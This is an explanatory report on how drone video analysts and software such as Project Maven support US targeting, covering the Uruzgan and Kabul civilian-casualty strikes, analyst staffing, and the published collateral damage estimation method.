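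The Chinese system Atlas leaves even more to the software. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes a demonstration shown on state television in March 2026, in which Atlas faced three similar-looking targets, identified the command vehicle by itself and sent drones to attack it. One Atlas command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96 drones, but in this demonstration the software did the identification that would otherwise take up the operator's time.

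Tests like these show that one person can send several drones to several targets. They are weaker evidence that one person can verify those targets, because nobody on a test range has to work out whether a truck belongs to a civilian. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator project aims to put one operator in charge of many kinds of unmanned vehicle. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators are testing whether competing products reduce the operator's workload, and the department plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

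### Staffing by area

RAND's plan to organise teams by area would reduce the number of feeds that need a live watcher, instead of giving each person more feeds. RAND took the idea from reality television, where one crew handles all the cameras on a set and leaves much of the detailed work on the recordings for later. Each area's crew would do only the live work, while a pool of analysts would do the work that could wait and supply extra people when a crew needed them.

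The crew's supervisor would see all the video from the area and decide which feeds could wait, a process RAND called triage. The supervisor would also look for ways to use one sensor to direct another. A single analyst would handle all communication with each supported unit to avoid confusion.

RAND's imaginary day in Baghdad shows how this could help. At 1 p.m., radar picks up a vehicle near a river, and the commander sends a patrol to investigate. The Reaper that has been watching a base leaves to follow the patrol, and a second Reaper points its narrow camera at the base. The analysts who have been watching the base all day keep watching it, using video from the second Reaper. If they had been tied to the first Reaper, they would have had to follow it to the river and leave the base to someone less familiar with it.

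At 4.30 p.m., a ground unit reports mortar fire. Analysts search recent wide-area recordings for the launcher's flash, and others join to support the two patrols that go after it. The crew grows to 14 people, then shrinks to five by the end of the day.

The additional analysts must already be on duty in the pool, so organising by area reduces the total staff only if they can do useful work between emergencies and much of the video can be analysed later. RAND did not calculate how large the pool would have to be, and it recommended trying the system in an exercise first.

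Triage is also risky because if the supervisor sets aside the wrong feed, nobody may notice a mortar team until an analyst reviews the recording hours later. That delay may not matter to someone studying a network of fighters over several weeks, but by then it is too late to warn a patrol or stop a strike.

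## Do more watchers prevent mistaken strikes?

More watchers don't reliably prevent mistaken strikes. A second or third watcher can catch something the first one missed, but nobody can see what the camera doesn't show, and a watcher's doubt helps only if it reaches the person who decides whether to strike. In two well-documented US strikes, many people watched for hours, and the military still killed civilians it had mistaken for fighters. In both cases, people picked the target without software proposing it.

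### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US special forces team was waiting to search Khod, a village in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. Three vehicles carrying about 30 civilians were driving nearby. A gunship crew watched the vehicles until 5.34 a.m., when it ran low on fuel and left. After that, the watchers depended on a single Predator drone.

*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs the morning from Army Major General Timothy McHale's official investigation. In this account, at least a dozen people watched the Predator's video at some point. The drone's pilot, sensor operator and mission coordinator were at Creech. The analysts were at Hurlburt Field, where their supervisor doubled every position because the analysts had dozens of people to follow. Two headquarters at Kandahar and another at Bagram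 also had the feed. In one of the Kandahar headquarters, a captain three weeks into the job did what McHale called "a pretty passive kind of watching" through the night while his senior colleagues slept.

Several of these people had doubts. At 5.36 a.m. the analysts typed that at least one child was near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two children. The sensor operator didn't believe children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. He then told the air controller on the ground about two "possible" children, although the typed messages, as an intelligence sergeant later read them to McHale, had no such qualifier. When the controller asked whether these were toddlers or teenagers, the crew answered "early teens" without asking the analysts, who later reduced their count to one adolescent. The controller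 replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

Shortly before 7 a.m. the vehicles turned away from Khod, and the crew wondered whether the vehicles were trying to flank the troops. The lead analyst typed that they seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the troops to be flanking them. The crew never passed either message on to the ground force. The pilot later told McHale's team that flanking was the more conservative assumption because it kept the troops safe, but one of the investigators, a former brigade commander, had taken "conservative" to mean not firing.

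Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer at Kandahar, raised the last objection soon after 8 a.m. He asked how far the vehicles were from the troops, and a colleague measured 12.8 kilometres. Cowan advised that there were no grounds for a strike, because he saw no hostile act or intent and children were probably present. His headquarters decided to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The ground commander did not know about this plan. Intercepted radio messages had convinced him that the Taliban were surrounding his team, and he sent two other helicopters to attack. He said later that he had told Kandahar beforehand, but the investigators couldn't check because their transcripts ended at 6.50 a.m. The helicopter crews could not see the Predator's video.

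The vehicles were 5.5 kilometres from the troops when the watchers first spotted them and about 15 kilometres away when the missiles hit. A colonel at Bagram who was watching the same video but hadn't looked at a map thought they were getting closer and pressed Kandahar for a strike. Estimates of how soon the vehicles could reach the troops ranged from 15 minutes to three hours.

The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* gives a death toll of 15 to 23, including two boys under five. Before the strike, the crew had told the ground team that the vehicles held 21 men and no women. Afterwards the crew noticed that nobody was running away, and then that some survivors were women and children who seemed to be trying to surrender.

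The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes McHale's conclusion that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy might not be an attacking force. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that he also blamed the command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence. The additional watchers helped somewhat, since the analysts were right about the vehicles' direction and Cowan was right that they showed no hostile intent. But the analysts also reported weapons and missed the women, and the crew readily passed those mistakes on.

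### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and well over 100 Afghan civilians at Kabul airport. Commanders received intelligence warnings of another attack, probably involving a white Toyota Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie said in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that they had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in 36 hours, some of which conflicted with what the drones showed.

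On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reapers watched a compound that the military linked to the Islamic State. A white Corolla stopped there at 8.52 a.m., and drones followed it for the next eight hours. KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians finds significant errors* reports that a strike cell in Qatar carried out the attack and that Major General Chris Donahue authorised it from Kabul. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) says that the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later interviewed 22 people directly involved. That figure roughly indicates how many people took part, though some may not have watched the video.

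The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who worked for a US aid group. The New York Times obtained 66 pages of Central Command's own investigation, which Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, compared with what the newspaper had learned from his family and colleagues. The watchers had found a sinister explanation for almost everything he did:

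| What the watchers saw | What they thought it meant | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at a building to collect a bag | A visit to an Islamic State safe house | Ahmadi was picking up a laptop from his boss's home |
| Men carefully loading containers into the car | Explosives | He was taking water home to his family |
| A winding route with many stops | An attempt to avoid surveillance | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
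| A man shutting a gate behind the car | An accomplice at a staging area | Ahmadi had arrived home |

Said told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the bag seemed more suspicious because the airport bomber had used a computer bag three days earlier.

The military had watched the Corolla all day, but it had very little time to watch the courtyard it fired on. The car backed into Ahmadi's courtyard at 4.51 p.m. and the missile hit at 4.53 p.m. The strike cell reported two men there. According to CBS News, a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody watching noticed. The strike killed three men and seven children.

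The only known warning about children came from outside the strike cell. The CIA, which was following the car with a separate drone, told the military that there were probably civilians in the area and possibly children in the car. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand reported in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the missile was already in the air by then. The CIA's separate camera might have helped more than additional analysts on the Reaper feeds, but only if the two teams could have talked in time.

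Analysts reported possible civilian deaths within 20 minutes of the strike. Two to three hours after it, they had reviewed the footage frame by frame and concluded that the strike had killed at least three children. They could see more once they had time to replay the video and were looking for civilians. Analysts at the Kansas ground station could also take a second look during a mission, using a wall display that ran 20 or 30 seconds behind, but that delay was too short for a frame-by-frame review.

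Said found no violation of the law of war. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him blaming an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved".

### How often do people attack the wrong target?

We can't tell from two strikes how common these mistakes are. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military at the research organisation CNA, said in an August 2018 comment quoted on CNA's *Larry Lewis* page that civilian casualties have two causes. The military may attack a valid target and also hit civilians nearby, or it may misidentify the target. The Uruzgan and Kabul strikes were both misidentifications, and in Kabul the watchers also missed the children in the courtyard.

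Using military data from mid-2010 to mid-2011, Lewis found that drone attacks in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as attacks by crewed aircraft (Common Dreams, 2013). This result is surprising because a drone can usually watch a target for much longer than a jet can. Drones and jets may have attacked different kinds of target, though, so the result doesn't prove that watching longer makes mistakes more likely. The figure also doesn't separate casualties caused by misidentification from other civilian casualties.

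CNA blamed weaknesses in the targeting process, not the aircraft. It also found that US drone strikes in Pakistan became less likely to harm civilians over several years, so using drones doesn't have to result in a high rate of civilian casualties.

*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, provides more detailed evidence. It analyses 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of these reports credible, meaning an airstrike had more likely than not harmed civilians. The newspaper visited the sites of 60 credible cases, and at 35 it could find the exact place of impact and interview survivors or witnesses.

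The causes looked different on the ground, according to figures that Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, took from the newspaper's review:

| Cause | Share of cases in the military's files | Share of cases at the sites visited | Share of deaths and injuries at the sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military misidentified the target | 4% | 17% | Nearly a third |
| The military failed to detect civilians | About 20% | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |

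The last column adds up to more than 100 percent, so some strikes must have involved both errors. Misidentification was fairly rare but did a lot of harm when it happened, probably because people who mistake a family home for a military base don't expect civilians inside.

These percentages are based on few cases. Even if they cover all 60 sites, 17 percent is only about ten strikes. The newspaper did not choose the sites at random, and not all of the strikes came from drones. The figures cover only strikes that harmed civilians, so they don't measure what share of all strikes hit the wrong target.

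Some of the cases support the argument for more surveillance. In September 2015, a strike on two houses in Mosul killed four civilians after analysts decided that men opening and closing a gate were controlling access to an Islamic State facility. The military's reviewers admitted that more video might have revealed women and ordinary family life. Before other strikes, the military recorded only seconds of footage. More video would have helped in these cases, but they don't show that having more people watch the same video would have helped.

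### Why extra watchers miss the same things

Suppose a child is near a target, and in one strike out of ten a roof or tree hides the child from the camera. In the other nine, each watcher has a 20 percent chance of missing the child, independently of the others. A single watcher would miss the child in 28 percent of strikes. Three watchers would all miss the child in about 11 percent, and ten watchers in about 10 percent. The second and third watchers help a great deal, but the next seven add almost nothing, because in nearly all the remaining misses the child is hidden from the camera.

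Extra watchers can also introduce errors. If each has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a shovel for a rifle, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 14 percent with three watchers and 40 percent with ten. Whether a larger crew is safer therefore depends partly on how it handles disagreement. If a crew sees a group as hostile after one report of a weapon but debates a single report of a child, more watchers could make a mistaken strike more likely. The Predator crew in Uruzgan did roughly this.

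These numbers are invented, but poor pictures do cause both kinds of mistake. On a video quality scale described by CorpWatch, the first Predators' cameras scored 5, which was enough to watch over troops in a vehicle but not to recognise them, even by their uniforms. An analyst needs video that scores 8 to tell a man from a woman or child, and 8.5 to follow someone firing an assault rifle. Newer Reaper cameras come close to 8. In 2011, a Predator strike in Afghanistan killed two US servicemen whom commanders had mistaken for the enemy. The father of one of them saw the video and could make out only "three blobs in really dark shadows".

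Even a perfect camera can't see indoors. Lewis told PBS that when the military hits a building, it doesn't know who is inside. In March 2017, a US strike on two snipers on a roof in Mosul set off explosives in the building and killed at least 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors. Elsewhere, watchers reported that no civilians were present when families were asleep during the Ramadan fast or staying inside because of the heat. In such places, an empty street is weak evidence that a house is empty, however many people watch the feed.

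Watchers also influence one another. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. In November 2016, a special operations team searching for an explosives factory near Raqqa, Syria, took white bags in a walled compound for ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of homemade bombs. The team hit a truck leaving the compound and saw what looked like a second explosion. The team treated this as proof and won approval to bomb three buildings. Reviewers later concluded that there had been no second explosion and the place was probably a cotton gin, according to Hathaway and Khan.

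People who share a briefing can easily make the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like independent confirmation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a 2009 ground battle in Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was approaching, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he wrote. He let his soldiers fire, and they wounded two other Rangers.

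Typed messages can make this worse. An analyst at Hurlburt Field told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that aircrews would interpret anything he typed "in the most hostile way", and that it was hard to take back. He sometimes used a private chat to discuss a possible sighting with the mission coordinator before posting it in the main channel. His video arrived slightly later than the aircrew's, and he said the crew might leave the analysts out when events moved quickly. Another analyst disagreed, saying his team kept confirming the target after a commander had authorised force.

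The effect of time pressure is harder to judge. McKenzie said that the Kabul strike "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces were under "extreme time pressure". One person told investigators that, just before the launch, new intelligence indicated that the expected attack had been delayed until the next day, but the strike team was afraid of losing the car. Time pressure can therefore cause a mistake even after hours of watching. But Khan found that strikes planned well in advance also frequently killed civilians, so time pressure isn't the whole explanation.

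According to Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, Said proposed assigning someone in the strike cell to argue against the others and point out that behaviour which seemed to fit an attack could also be harmless. That might have helped in Kabul, where a skeptic could have asked why a bomber would spend the day driving colleagues around. It would have helped less in Uruzgan, where the analysts and the lawyer had already raised objections but needed a direct way to reach the ground commander.

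### The strikes that never happened

Investigators mostly study strikes that went wrong, so the best-documented cases make human checking look worse than it is. The casualty files would look the same even if analysts stopped fifty mistaken strikes for every one they let through. Said, who investigated the Kabul strike, called it "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions from it about other drone strikes. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argued instead that his findings raised questions about the methods behind the whole programme.

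Analysts sometimes stop strikes. According to CorpWatch, an Air Force lieutenant at Langley gave reporters the example of seeing a child and a woman at a building and telling the team to call off the attack. One of the analysts who spoke to the Bureau said that video analysts could tell a crew to abort in some circumstances. Neither account indicates how often this happens.

There appears to be no public count of strikes called off because a watcher saw civilians or doubted the target. The military has collected some cases. The Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* describes a page on a classified network where staff could share information about civilian casualties and "near-incidents". Even a full count of cancelled strikes would not show how much extra watchers help, because commanders also cancel when the weather is bad or the target drives away. Researchers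 would also need to know why each strike was cancelled, who raised the doubt, and how many people were watching.

The missing records also hide failures. In July 2016, US special operations forces bombed what they believed were Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. They had hit houses where families were sheltering, and more than 120 villagers died, according to Khan. The Pentagon defended its Kabul strike for more than two weeks and changed its account a week after The New York Times published evidence that Ahmadi had been carrying water.

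## How has automated video analysis changed the analyst's job?

Software now does some of the searching, counting and record-keeping that video analysts used to do by hand. It also gets possible targets more quickly to the people who plan strikes. There appears to be no public evidence that it has reduced the number of analysts who watch each drone feed, and the best-known productivity figures measure other things.

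### Why the Pentagon turned to software

By 2016, some drone video had no analyst. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, watched video from small drones in Baghdad that year and asked who was analysing it. Nobody was, according to a Modern War Institute article by Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, then the head of US special operations. They cite an estimate that US Central Command collected about 700,000 hours of video in 2017, as much as 80 cameras would record running nonstop all year.

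Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 to automate video analysis. Shanahan, its director, described the problem a month later in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission*. Teams of three, about the size of the crews RAND had observed, searched the video for activity and labelled it. About 60 percent of the footage was of no interest because the aircraft was flying to or from the place it had to watch, and clouds obscured some of the rest. Analysts spent 80 percent of their time on routine tasks, such as typing what they saw into a spreadsheet.

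Shanahan wanted to give analysts that time back. If software did all the routine work, each would have five times as much time for analysis, even if the crew stayed the same size.

He did not promise smaller crews. In November 2017 he told the military journal OTH, "I do not believe we have ever shown that there is a people savings", and he worried that leaders would remove analysts too early. Allen (2017) also expected that Maven would not pay for itself through salary savings, because the thousands of drone video analysts had other, more valuable work to do.

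### How the software finds objects

Maven began with object detection, finding and labelling things in a picture. People first mark the vehicles, buildings and people in a large set of images. A computer then adjusts a neural network until its output matches those labels. Allen reported that people had labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven by December 2017 and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. The images had to cover many altitudes and camera angles because a truck looks different from above than from the side.

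The trained network examines new video frame by frame. When it detects an object, the analyst's screen shows a box around it and a confidence level. Other software calculates the object's position on a map. Shanahan said this would let analysts use the detections for targeting.

Special operations forces in Somalia were among the first to use Maven. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, described their experience in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The software might detect a person in one frame and miss the same person in the next, so the boxes it drew around people flickered. At 30 frames per second, even software that detected someone in 90 percent of frames would drop the box about three times a second. Maven also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

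The Maven team sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them adjust the software. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Doubters on the Maven team began to change their minds when the software marked someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Manson said the software worked poorly for years afterwards, and Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that its early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

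Shultz and Clarke put the accuracy of the early detections at about 50 percent, with many false ones. The software also had trouble telling men, women and children apart, so it would have been little help with the question the watchers in Uruzgan disagreed about.

### What false alarms and misses cost

Users can set how confident the software must be before it marks an object. A lower threshold catches more real targets but produces more false alarms. In this invented example, a drone films 1,000 vehicles in a day, and ten of them carry weapons:

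| Threshold | Armed vehicles marked | Armed vehicles missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| High | 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% |

If each alert takes two minutes to check, an analyst spends about three and a half hours on alerts at the low threshold and about half an hour at the high threshold, but the high threshold leaves three more armed vehicles unmarked. A false alarm mostly wastes time if the analyst rejects it, but it could contribute to a mistaken strike if the analyst accepts it. How much a missed vehicle matters depends on whether anybody else is watching.

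In the best-known comparison between people and Maven, reported by Manson in Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Maven did worse outside deserts, which featured heavily in its training images.

Suppose there are 100 tanks. The soldiers would miss 16 and the software would miss 40. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only six or seven tanks, so together they would find about 94. The real gain would be smaller, because camouflage that hides a tank from a soldier may also hide it from the software. The soldiers would still have to examine every image to achieve this gain. If they looked only at what the software had marked, they would find 60 tanks at most.

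Analysts can therefore use the same software to check for targets they missed, which improves the search but saves no staff, or to select which video they watch, which saves staff but means they don't see the targets the software misses. Software that finds 60 percent of tanks would be a poor replacement for an analyst who finds 84 percent, but it would still be much better than leaving video unwatched.

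These scores are nearly three years old, and developers keep retraining the software. Noticing when it fails has become part of the analyst's job. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that Maven handled snow and tanks badly when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The US team gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the columns of tanks heading for Kyiv. Soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps also noticed the software getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024).

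There appears to be no newer public test of Maven against human analysts. A new test would also need to match the task. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson, a former head of analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), explains that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while someone choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Pierson adds that models can quickly go out of date as armies modify their equipment.

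### From marking objects to planning strikes

Google, an early partner in Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then built Maven Smart System, which combines the software's detections with other intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 account from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, including the detection software, while Maven Smart System is the platform users see on their screens.

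Drone video is only one of Maven's inputs. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. Possible targets appear in yellow boxes on live drone or satellite pictures. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

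If the software marked the pickup truck in the earlier example, a user could select it and see which aircraft or other weapons were nearby. The platform ranks the options and lets the user compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result without changing programs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven day to day in its early years, estimated that staff had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

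Cukor's figure helps explain why the platform can speed up targeting even if its object detection is mediocre. Much of the time saved comes from no longer copying coordinates, looking up aircraft and requesting approval through separate systems.

Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that people had been involved at six points in the decision cycle. Computers were replacing them at three of those points, and at another the human was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Analysts therefore spend less time producing detections and more time confirming or rejecting them.

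Automated analysis has changed the job for only some analysts. Pierson wrote in January 2026 that US intelligence and defence organisations still relied mainly on people to scan imagery, partly because analysts are personally accountable for their conclusions and have little guidance on how far to trust a confidence score. That June, in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, NGA's Rear Admiral Michael Baker said that analysts there first run computer vision on images to help identify which ones deserve attention, then work out what the objects in them mean. The agency feeds the analysts' observations back into its AI systems to help improve them.

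Maven Smart System is spreading quickly. In March 2026, the Pentagon ordered that it become a permanent programme with stable funding, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands. Many of these users are not video analysts. Terrill (2026) notes in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that Marines also use it to file routine situation reports.

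### Language models and AI agents

The newest tools in Maven Smart System use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Users can ask questions in ordinary language and analyse documents they upload. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that the models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. Computer vision, rather than a language model, still finds objects such as trucks in the video.

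Some tools are AI agents, software that can carry out several steps of a task by itself. CSIS describes Maven Agent Studio, a feature that provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. An analyst working this way would have to judge whether the detection was right and whether the recommendation made sense.

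The best-documented agents work on logistics. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* describes tools that specialists at US Transportation Command built inside Maven Smart System in 2026. About half of them were still in use that autumn. One tool summarises the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, which an official said used to take four or five people hours. This is a clear claim of saved labour, but summarising records is a different job from watching live video for a gunman.

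### Where the productivity claims come from

A targeting cell of about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps reportedly matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. This claim comes from Probasco's 2024 paper, for which a research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended an exercise. The comparison doesn't include the number of targets, hours or mistakes for either cell. The newer cell was also working in exercises, where units fired at practice targets, and it benefited from two decades of improvements in satellites and communications.

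CSET and CSIS both repeated the claim in 2026, but they took it from the 2024 paper, so it still has only one source. Both cells chose targets and matched them to weapons, which is a later stage than the exploitation crews' work of watching a feed.

In Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article, one targeting officer estimated that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That would cut the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The estimate doesn't measure how often he was right, and it covers only his review of targets that a person or a system had already found.

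According to Probasco, Army leaders in 2024 hoped firing units would make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. Tom's Hardware reported that by March 2026, NGA's director was saying Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. This later figure counts software output that somebody still has to check, rather than decisions. At the officer's rate of 80 an hour, checking 1,000 recommendations an hour would keep 12 or 13 people fully occupied, so faster software can increase the need for human reviewers.

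Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process 5,000 targets a day with language models and 1,000 without them. An unnamed NGA official in her book also described a fivefold gain, so the two claims may have the same origin. Five thousand a day is about 208 an hour, far below the NGA director's figure, which suggests that the director and the unnamed official were counting different things. The language models included Anthropic's Claude. In 2026, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their military work, a decision Anthropic challenged in court. A replacement could be faster or slower.

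Actual strikes are fewer. Stanley said Maven helped US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days in the 2026 Iran war, about 340 a day. That number also depended on how many aircraft and weapons were available and how many targets planners had chosen beforehand.

### What would show that the ratio has changed?

The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which similar crews watched similar feeds with and without the software. Researchers would need to count everyone who worked on each feed, including people elsewhere who checked the alerts, and record how many incidents each crew missed or wrongly reported.

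Suppose three analysts used to cover one feed and, with video analysis software, now cover three. If they still catch the same share of incidents, the software has cut the ratio from three analysts per feed to one. If they miss more, the force has accepted a lower standard, which it could have done without the software. If the three analysts instead still cover one feed but write better reports, their work has improved but the ratio hasn't changed.

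Analysts could become much more productive without any change in the number assigned to each sensor. If software allowed the 20 analysts on Shanahan's wide-area sensor to cover 60 percent of its data instead of 6 to 12 percent, each would get through five to ten times as much, but there would still be 20 analysts per sensor. This seems more likely than a cut in staff, because commanders had so much unexamined video that analysts could review in the time saved. Staff cuts were not possible for small drones whose video nobody analysed.

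A fall in the total workforce would be weaker evidence of automation's effect, because the Air Force's switch to shared teams could also reduce the number of people per feed. A fair count of the workforce would also include the people who label images, retrain the software and keep it running.

Staffing rules would be easier to check. Shanahan predicted in 2017 that, for at least the first few months, analysts would keep staring at the screen while the software tracked the same objects perfectly well, which he called "the worst of both worlds". If a force keeps requiring one analyst to watch each screen, better software cannot bring the ratio below one analyst per feed.

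## How is the risk to civilians estimated before a strike?

Before a planned US strike, trained analysts estimate how many civilians it would kill or injure. They work out how far the weapon's effects reach, which buildings lie within that distance and how many people those buildings usually hold. Under the published method, a higher authority makes the decision if the estimate is high. Analysts make the estimate assuming that the military has identified the target correctly, so it does little to prevent mistakes like those in Uruzgan and Kabul.

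### Five questions

The newest full version of the method in public is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Its successor is classified, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. The 2015 method consists of five questions, which the staff must answer in order:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards within reach of the weapon's effects?
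3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

Answering the first question, by identifying the target, is mainly other people's job. The analyst who makes the estimate only confirms that they have done it. If they haven't, the process stops.

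The analyst draws a "collateral hazard area" around the target and looks for anything civilian inside it. The area's size depends on the weapon and includes an allowance for missing the aim point. The Joint Staff briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) lists civilian sites such as schools, hospitals, places of worship, homes and markets. A building whose purpose is unknown also counts as civilian.

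Level 1 of the analysis covers the first two questions. It uses a single hazard area, big enough for nearly every non-nuclear weapon the US has. If that area contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the commander can choose almost any weapon. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analyst turns to the third question, which can take up to three more levels. At Level 2 the analyst considers only guided weapons, and at Level 3 a particular warhead and fuse. Level 4 accounts for how well nearby buildings would withstand a blast, and usually requires the bomb to explode underground or inside the target. The hazard area generally shrinks with each level, but the commander has fewer options.

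At the first three levels, a low estimate means that a person standing unprotected outside the hazard area has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound, so there may still be some risk.

If civilians are still inside the area after these steps, the analyst estimates casualties at Level 5. The calculation for each building is:

Casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000 square feet) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

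The casualty factor is 1 if the analyst has to count everyone in the affected part of the building, and 0.25 if the building lies only in the outer half of the hazard area. Tables for each region give the number of people per 1,000 square feet, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays.

### A worked example

Suppose the pickup truck from the earlier example drives into a shed at the edge of a village, and the watchers confirm that it is carrying a mortar. A two-storey house stands near the shed, and an open-air market is farther away. All the numbers in this example are invented.

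The house and the market are both inside the hazard area at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 3, using a smaller warhead with a delayed fuse takes the market out of the area, but not the house. At Level 4, the analyst checks how the house is built. It is ordinary brick, and half of it is still inside the area, so the analyst has to estimate casualties.

Each of the house's two floors measures 50 by 20 feet, for a total of 2,000 square feet, of which 1,000 are affected. The house is in the outer half of the hazard area, so the casualty factor is 0.25. The regional table lists two people per 1,000 square feet by day and six at night. The estimate is therefore 0.5 casualties by day and 1.5 at night, which the analyst rounds up to one and two.

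Who may approve the strike depends on the casualty threshold:

| Threshold | Result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too high by day and at night | The Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated the decision |
| 1 | Low by day, too high at night | The commander on the spot, for a daytime attack only |
| 2 | Low at both times | The commander on the spot, at any time |

The video analysts' observations can also change the estimate. The table assumes that four people are in the house by day. If the video analysts had watched it for a week and usually counted twelve, the analyst making the estimate would use that number instead, and the daytime estimate would rise from one to two. With a threshold of one, the decision would then go to a higher authority. When nobody has had time to watch the house, the analyst making the estimate relies on the regional average.

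If a target is about to escape, there may not be time for the full procedure, and an aircrew or an air controller on the ground can make a "field" estimate instead, usually by voice. This estimate typically leaves out the Level 4 analysis of buildings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it a degraded form of the method that creates more risk.

### What the estimate leaves out

The method does not count passers-by the military can't predict, such as people walking or driving past. It also assumes the weapon works properly, and it ignores secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off ammunition stored in the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders never to treat the result as a precise casualty count.

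The general who approved a March 2017 strike in Mosul that set off explosives in a building did not know that more than 100 civilians were inside. Bad weather had kept drones from filming the building for two days, Defense Daily reports. The officer who investigated the strike concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known the civilians were there.

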